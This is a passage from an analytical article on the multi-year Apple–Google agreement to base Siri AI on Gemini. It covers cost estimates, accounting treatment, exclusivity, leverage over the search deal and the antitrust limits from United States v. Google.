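| Google Cloud's annual revenue | Over $70 billion | $1 billion ÷ $70 billion | About 1.4% |
| Google Cloud's backlog | $240 billion | $5 billion ÷ $240 billion | About 2% |
| Apple's revenue, fiscal 2026 | $479 billion | $1 billion ÷ $479 billion | About 0.2% |
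| Apple's active devices | Over 2.5 billion | $1 billion ÷ 2.5 billion | About 40 cents each a year |
| Google's yearly payment to Apple for search | About $20 billion | $1 billion ÷ $20 billion | 5%, or about 18 days' worth |

The Google Cloud figures come from Alphabet and describe the end of 2025. The revenue figure is a run rate, meaning the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The backlog is the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered, so the table compares it with Munster's estimate of the whole contract's value. Revenue had grown 48% in a year and the backlog 55% in a single quarter, so Apple's share of both is probably smaller by now. A $5 billion contract would be large for Google but not extraordinary, since Google Cloud signed more deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

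On 2 November 2026, Apple reported its revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 26 September. It said the number of active devices had reached a new high but did not update January's figure of more than 2.5 billion. The 40 cents is an average over all these devices, including many too old to run Apple Intelligence. If only one device in four could use the new Siri, the payment would be about $1.60 per eligible device.

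A cost per request would be more useful, but it cannot be calculated from the published numbers. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, said on the November earnings call that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Rijo. That is about 910 billion a year, so $1 billion would be roughly a tenth of a cent per request. But Ternus was counting all Siri requests, including those to the old version, and most of them probably never reach Google. If 1% did, the cost would be about 11 cents each. Apple has not disclosed the percentage, and part of the payment presumably covers training and the rights to Gemini.

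The search comparison is also approximate because the $20 billion figure is from 2022, though heise and others still use it as the current yearly amount. Google does not publish a newer one. Alphabet reported $16.6 billion in traffic acquisition costs for the last quarter of 2025 alone, but that total covers all the partners that send it users. If Google still pays Apple about $20 billion a year and Apple pays about $1 billion under this agreement, Google pays about $19 billion a year more than it receives. At that rate, Munster's $5 billion equals three months of search payments, much as Pixel Envy observed. Nobody has reported that the companies subtract one payment from the other.

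The payment also looks small beside the cost of building AI data centres. MacRumors compares Apple's capital spending of $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025 with the roughly $90 billion it expected Google to spend in 2026. Alphabet then announced in February that it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion during the year. Apple's capital spending fell to about $9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

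A former Apple executive told the Financial Times that the deal was "a necessary byproduct" of Apple's decision not to invest in AI on its rivals' scale. This is plausible, since Apple can use a leading model and the machines to run it without paying for either up front. But the fall in Apple's capital spending does not show how much it pays Google, because that spending also covers many other things, such as shops, offices and manufacturing equipment, and Apple already had more AI servers than it was using.

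### Where the cost appears in Apple's accounts

On the November call, Apple finance chief Kevan Parekh said of Siri AI that "the associated cloud costs will be recognized through services cost of sales", according to Snell. Services cost of sales is what Apple spends to provide the App Store, iCloud, Apple Music and its other services. It would presumably include Google's bills for hosting Cloud Pro and the cost of running Siri AI on Apple's own servers.

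Parekh also described a change in how Apple accounts for revenue. When Apple sells a device, it defers part of the price, reporting it as revenue gradually over the life of the device. The deferred part pays for services that come with the device at no extra charge, such as Maps and basic iCloud storage. From the December quarter, it will also cover Siri AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Apple sells an iPhone for $1,000 and assigns $20 of the price to Siri AI. It receives the full $1,000 at the sale but reports $980 as revenue then and $5 in each of the next four years. Apple therefore reports the $20 in the same years as the cost of answering the customer's questions. Apple has not disclosed the real amount per device.

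Apple's services brought in $30.7 billion and cost $7.5 billion to provide in the quarter that ended on 27 June 2026, according to Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, was 75.6%. The public could not yet use Siri AI, so this quarter provides a baseline. A payment of $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter, would have added about 3% to the cost of services and lowered the margin to about 74.8%.

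A fall of that size in a later quarter would still not show how much Apple pays Google, because the Services margin also changes with the mix of services customers buy, and Siri AI's costs include Apple's own servers. Apple's overall margin is an even worse guide. Parekh said that both accounting changes would affect it. Apple expects it to drop from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter, but Snell attributes this to the sharp rise in memory chip prices.

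Apple may not count everything it pays Google as a cost of Services. Renting TPUs to train a model, for example, probably falls under research and development. Apple spent $45.77 billion on R&D in fiscal 2026, up 32%, or about $11 billion, from the year before, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026). In the June filing, Apple attributed the rise up to that point mainly to infrastructure, including investments in AI, and to employee costs. Even if Apple had counted a full $1 billion for Google as R&D, that would explain only about a tenth of the increase. The rest went to other suppliers, Apple's own equipment and its staff.

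Apple has not made public what Siri AI's servers cost. Rijo notes that on the November call neither Ternus nor Parekh gave the figure or said how much of the work Google's infrastructure handles. Apple's security engineers named Google Cloud as the supplier in June, at least for Cloud Pro, contrary to the claim in *What Does Apple Do?* (Sean, 2026) that Apple has still not named the cloud that runs Siri AI.

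### What Apple's purchase commitments reveal

Companies must also tell investors about large purchases they have committed to, which could include an agreement with a minimum payment. The largest such commitment in Apple's latest results is for manufacturing and has little to do with Google. Apple had signed $89.7 billion of these orders, according to Sean. Snell reports that the total grew by $33 billion in one quarter, driven by memory prices.

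A smaller category is more relevant. In the June filing, Apple listed $27.6 billion of "unconditional purchase obligations", payments that it must make whether or not it still wants the goods or services. They consist mainly of supplier arrangements, licensed intellectual property and content, and distribution rights. A licence for Gemini or a minimum commitment to Google Cloud would fit this description. Apple gives the total for each fiscal year but does not name any supplier:

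| Fiscal year | Apple's obligations | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, last three months | $2.1 billion | Not comparable |
| 2027 | $7.7 billion | 13% |
| 2028 | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| 2029 | $5.4 billion | 18% |
| 2030 | $5.5 billion | 18% |
| All later years | $0.6 billion | More than the total |

The total for each full year up to 2030 is large enough to include a firm commitment of $1 billion. But the totals could instead reflect film rights, chip designs or another company's cloud services, all of which Apple has bought for years. They would also leave out any charges that depend only on use, because Apple owes those only if people use Siri. If the contract has no minimum, Apple could pay billions of dollars under it without those payments appearing in the table.

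The table's last row shows that, as of June, Apple had not committed to paying Google $1 billion in any full year after September 2030, unless the commitment was of a kind the table doesn't cover.

That qualification matters because some licences appear elsewhere. A company can record a licence as an intangible (non-physical) asset and spread the cost over the years it uses the licence. The net value of Apple's intangible assets almost doubled in nine months, from $13.3 billion to $25.4 billion, while its other long-term liabilities rose by $13.5 billion. These changes would fit a large purchase of rights that Apple will pay for over several years, possibly including Gemini, since that agreement began during the same months. But the increase in intangible assets is more than twice Munster's estimate for the whole contract. If the published prices are roughly right, most of the increase must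 be for something else, and Apple does not say whether it includes Gemini.

Apple's June filing combines licences with content and distribution rights in one total, so readers cannot tell how much of the money is for AI, let alone for Google. Cape Fear Advisors read Apple's annual report, filed on 3 November, as showing the company's AI bills "in rent and licenses", on a schedule that runs to 2030. That reasonably describes Apple's approach of renting and licensing much of what its rivals build.

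## How long the agreement lasts and how far it binds each side

Apple and Google have still said only that the agreement is "multi-year", and neither has said how it could end. Kahn and Nolan listed the duration among the unanswered questions the day after the announcement, and nobody appears to have answered it since.

In their joint statement, Google and Apple said only that the "next generation" of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Apple described new versions of its models about once a year, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it keeps up that pace, it will replace the generation covered by the statement in 2027, while the multi-year agreement is still running. The agreement therefore presumably covers something more, such as later generations, a continuing right to use the current models, or the servers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

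### Whether the agreement is exclusive

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the agreement is exclusive, but the press has reported that it is not. TechBriefly (2026) attributes this to an unnamed source familiar with the matter, and Kahn and Nolan state it as fact without giving a source. A non-exclusive agreement would fit how both companies behave. Google supplies Gemini to other phone makers, and it is a default app on Samsung's phones, as Joux (2026) notes in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*. Apple still offers ChatGPT and develops its own models.

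Apple could still have made a narrower promise, agreeing to use no other outside company's technology in Apple Foundation Models while keeping the right to offer ChatGPT as a separate option. Most of the evidence from Apple's 2026 software concerns such options, not the models behind Siri.

### ChatGPT and other outside models in iOS 27

Apple's 2024 deal with OpenAI was not exclusive either. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple eventually wanted to offer a range of AI services, much as Safari offers several search engines. In January 2026, Apple said the Google agreement would not affect the ChatGPT feature, according to iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google’s Brain Over OpenAI’s Ambition*. Pixel Envy quotes a Financial Times passage in which the analyst Gene Munster predicted instead that the feature would "die on the vine" because it made little economic sense for Apple to have two large models.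 But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own service, so keeping the feature costs Apple far less than running a second large model would.

By May, OpenAI was preparing possible legal action because its deal with Apple had not brought the benefits it expected, according to Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026). Users had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers, and Siri showed less information than the ChatGPT app. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) adds that Apple's plan to add other chatbots was apparently not among the complaints, because OpenAI had never expected to be the only one.

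Those other chatbots were supposed to arrive through a feature called Extensions. Days before Apple's June conference, Bloomberg reported that users would be able to choose any AI service that supported Extensions, including Claude and Google's Gemini chatbot, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). Apple then left the feature out of its keynote. It had built a settings panel and an App Store section for it but kept both switched off, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*. The Next Web's guesses, all plausible, are that Apple wanted to avoid complicating its talks with EU regulators, provoking OpenAI or distracting from its own assistant.

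ChatGPT remained available in the June test version of iOS 27, where users could hold down the text field in the new Siri app to choose between Siri and ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). The app went back to Siri whenever the user closed and reopened it, and 9to5Mac found no way to make ChatGPT the permanent default.

In July, Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of seeking Apple's trade secrets, partly by asking Apple employees to bring parts and prototypes to job interviews (JURIST, *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026). The suit concerns hardware, and contrary to Munster's prediction, Apple kept ChatGPT in iOS 27, which it released on 14 September (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* still explains how to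 turn the feature on. But Apple has made ChatGPT less convenient to use in the new Siri AI, which draws on Gemini. Users have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and cannot turn off the confirmation step, although users of the older Siri can.

On the day of the release, a researcher who goes by "pdfu" reported finding code in Apple's private software frameworks for a mechanism called Model Delegation. It would let Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). AppleInsider went further in its headline, *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026). Code that lets a user pick another assistant does not show that Apple could easily replace the models behind its own assistant, or what its contract with Google permits.

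Apple tells developers in *What's new in iOS 27* that the software interface for its on-device model now also works with Claude, Gemini and any other provider that meets its technical standard. Apple has therefore not promised Google that it will keep competing models out of iPhone apps.

### Is Gemini still a stopgap?

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to replace Gemini with a large model of its own. No news organisation appears to have reported that Apple has finished or abandoned that model. The only evidence from spring 2026 that Apple was still developing models independently is indirect. Joux wrote in October that the agreement gives Apple time to develop its own AI, but this is an interpretation of Apple's strategy, not a report on the model's progress.

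Apple's June announcement also suggests that doing without Google would take more than the original plan of swapping one large model for another. Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine its other models, so it would need both a replacement for Cloud Pro and a new source of high-quality answers for training those models. A large model of its own could serve both purposes.

Kahn and Nolan note that Apple has learned from suppliers of important technology, such as chips, before making its own, but has used Google's search engine for years without building a competitor. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, told analysts in January that making its own chips and modems gives the company "more control over our roadmap", according to Snell. Joux gives a less encouraging example, Apple Maps, which Apple launched in 2012 to avoid depending on Google's maps. It was late and worse than Google's, and Apple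 had to back down.

Apple pays for Gemini, as it did for chips. Search is a poor comparison because Google pays Apple for it, so building a search engine would cost Apple both the engineering and a large part of its income. But $1 billion a year for Gemini, if that figure is right, is very little compared with what leading AI companies spend. Apple's main reason to replace Gemini would therefore be control, since it is unlikely to save money.

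### What Apple could keep after the agreement ends

A distilled model does not need its teacher in order to run. If the agreement ended tomorrow, the models on customers' phones would still work, and so would the two on Apple's own servers. Whether Apple could legally go on using them is a different matter. The contract might contain any of these terms:

- Apple owns the models outright and may keep using and changing them.
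- Apple may keep running the existing versions but may not use them to train new ones.
- Apple must stop using the models after a transition period.

The last would be difficult to carry out, because Apple has already installed models on many devices and some owners never update their software. Apple's lawyers would surely have tried to avoid it. The restriction on training seems more plausible, and it could cause trouble for years. Apple has presumably saved many of Gemini's answers. It could train its next models on those, or on answers from AFM 3, which would pass on some of what AFM 3 learned from Gemini. Google might want to prohibit both after the agreement ends.

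Apple would also have to replace whatever Google supplies continuously:

| What Google supplies | If Google stopped | Possible replacement | What the contract would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's outputs for training | Current models still run, but Apple loses the teacher for new ones | Another company's model, or a large one of Apple's own | Whether Apple may reuse saved outputs |
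| Servers for Cloud Pro | Siri's hardest requests fail or go to a weaker model | NVIDIA servers at another cloud company, or Apple's own | Notice period, and whether Apple may move the model |
| TPU chips for training | Apple needs other chips for its next models | Amazon's or NVIDIA's chips | Whether this agreement or a separate one covers them |
| Any newer versions of Gemini | Apple's models gradually fall behind | The same as for training outputs | Whether Apple receives them at all |

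The training chips are probably the easiest to replace. Apple designed its training software to work on several companies' hardware, and it was renting TPUs before this agreement, so it might be able to keep renting them after the agreement ends.

Moving Cloud Pro would take longer. Other cloud companies have NVIDIA's chips, but the privacy system also relies on Google's Titan security chip and on a ledger of the Google hardware that Apple accepts. Apple would need to qualify another company's machines and work out how to verify what software they run. If Cloud Pro contains Gemini's parameters, Apple would also need Google's permission to move the model.

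Switching to a new teacher model would also create a technical problem. At least one of Apple's models uses Google's token vocabulary, but Claude or a GPT model may split the same sentence into different tokens. Apple could still train its models on their written answers, but to use their probabilities it would have to convert between vocabularies or retrain its models with a new one. Apple would also need a contract allowing it to train on the new teacher's outputs, from a company willing to help a potential competitor.

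### How much leverage Google has

In a June column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Bloomberg's Parmy Olson argued that Apple had handed power to a rival and was becoming "a wrapper around Google's capabilities", meaning a product that presents another company's model as its own service. Once Apple has built its AI around Google's technology, replacing it would be expensive and disruptive, and Google could use this to demand better terms on search. Olson sees this as part of a wider shift of power to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which own the data centres that AI depends on.

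Apple is an unusual customer. It reportedly has broader access to Gemini than most customers, it controls Siri's design and the software that sends each request to a model, and it can buy from Google's competitors.

"Wrapper" is a fair description of Siri AI's Cloud Pro model if that model is a modified Gemini, since it also runs in Google's buildings. The term doesn't fit the other four models well, because Apple trained them itself and they run on machines that Apple or its customers own. If Google cut off access, most of Siri would keep working, whereas a real wrapper would stop.

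The reply has weak points too. Only one unnamed source has described Apple's broad access to Gemini, and nobody has reported that the access would outlast the contract. Apple also has fewer alternative suppliers than it appears to, because it is now suing OpenAI, and Anthropic was reportedly much more expensive. Controlling the product helps Apple less with the hardest requests, which need a model that it apparently could not build alone in time.

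If Google refused to renew the agreement unless Apple accepted less for search, Apple could turn to Anthropic, whose reported price implies at least $2 billion a year. That is $1 billion more than Apple reportedly pays Google, and 5% of the roughly $20 billion that Google pays Apple for search. By this rough calculation, Apple would do better to pay Anthropic if Google demanded a cut much larger than 5%. If the disruption of switching cost Apple another $1 billion a year for a while, the limit would be about 10%, or $2 billion. These prices are old or unconfirmed, and a Siri that got worse for a year could cost Apple more in lost iPhone sales than either sum. Still, Google could probably win a modest concession but probably couldn't dictate the search deal.

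Default search contracts are limited to one year, so Apple and Google have to renegotiate theirs while the multi-year Gemini agreement is running. During that time, Google presumably has to keep supplying Apple whatever happens in the search talks. Google's leverage would be greatest when the Gemini agreement is about to expire, but outsiders do not know when that is. Apple also has some leverage, since it could offer Safari's default position to another company each year.

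Google's obligations are even less clear. Neither company has said how long Google must keep Cloud Pro's servers running or how much capacity it has promised. If Apple left, Google would lose a prestigious customer and a small part of its cloud revenue, but it could rent the NVIDIA chips to someone else.

### What the antitrust judgment covers

The legal limits on Google's contracts come from *United States v. Google*, the case about its dominance in search. The court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies through what the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* calls "exclusive distribution agreements", under which Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta decided the main remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December. According to Mondaq, the remedies last six years.

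Mehta's restrictions cover Gemini because he wanted to stop Google from using similar contracts to dominate AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It may still pay for default placement if the contract is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year. Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reprints the court's list of prohibited terms, which includes any that stop a partner from distributing another company's generative AI product at the same time.

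All these rules restrict what Google can demand from companies that distribute its products. Under the Gemini agreement, Apple buys technology to use inside its own product. Some invented examples show the difference:

| Arrangement in the United States | Effect of the remedies |
|---|---|
| Google pays Apple to keep Google as Safari's default for three years | Not allowed, because it lasts more than a year |
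| Google pays Apple for one year to preinstall the Gemini app, and Apple may still offer ChatGPT | Allowed |
| Google pays Apple to preinstall the Gemini app and leave out ChatGPT | Not allowed, because it is exclusive |
| Apple pays Google for several years for a model it uses inside Siri | Probably outside the rules |
| Google licenses the model only if Apple keeps Google as Safari's default | Unclear |

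The final judgment has broader wording than the September summary, which leaves some doubt about whether the one-year limit covers this agreement. The text published by the US Department of Justice applies the limit to agreements about the "distribution, preload, placement, display, use, license, or assignment of an access point for" Google's search, browser and assistant apps and "any Google GenAI Product". If "use" and "license" are read separately from "access point", a contract that required Apple to use or license Gemini for several years might break the limit. But every item in the list can also be read as referring to an access point, such as an icon or button that opens a Google product. Siri doesn't open a Google product when it uses Apple's models.

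The narrower reading fits the case better because the harm the court found came from how Google distributed its products. The companies' announcement of a "multi-year" agreement five weeks after the judgment also supports this reading, since they would hardly have made it if their lawyers thought a one-year limit applied. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

The answer could change if the agreement contains more than the companies have disclosed. Kahn and Nolan speculated that the agreement might eventually lead Apple to preinstall the Gemini app. If Google paid for the preinstallation, the rules on exclusivity and length would apply.

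The last row of the table matters for Olson's argument. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the September ruling, Google may not require placement of its search engine as a condition of licensing any of its applications. If a custom Gemini model counts as an application, Google could not openly make supplying it conditional on remaining Safari's default search engine. But a model supplied to another company's engineers is not obviously an application, and Google could still take a harder line in two separate negotiations.

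Google and the government have both appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states gave notice on 3 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding itself and argues that Apple "sensibly chose" its search engine because it was the best, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. In July, the government asked that the trial judge consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October, the filing date on the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The limits on Gemini contracts will presumably disappear if Google wins outright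 and could become stricter if the government wins.

### Competition objections to the agreement

42neurons reports in *Google & Apple close multi-year non exclusive deal* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI made the competing chatbot Grok, objected to an "unreasonable concentration of power" on the day of the announcement. Musk had an obvious commercial interest, but his concern is reasonable. Google already makes Android, and as Joux points out, its AI will now be part of nearly every expensive smartphone sold outside China. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have replied to Musk.

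The concentration is more serious if Google receives iPhone users' data. Joux writes that Google will gain access to their requests and could use them to pull further ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. That contradicts Apple's description of Private Cloud Compute. If the system works as Apple describes, Google gains money, prestige and experience from the agreement, but not the user data that would make its lead hard to challenge. A better Siri still hurts Google's rivals, because it gives iPhone owners less reason to open ChatGPT or Claude.

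Olson warned that closer ties could give courts another reason to separate parts of the two companies' relationship. Joux thinks the companies consider this risk small, since Mehta allowed the search payments to continue. So far, no regulator or competitor appears to have filed a formal complaint against the Gemini agreement. A separate dispute has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union. According to The Next Web, Apple and the European Commission disagree over how rival assistants should get access to the functions that Siri uses, and they would disagree whichever company had supplied the model.
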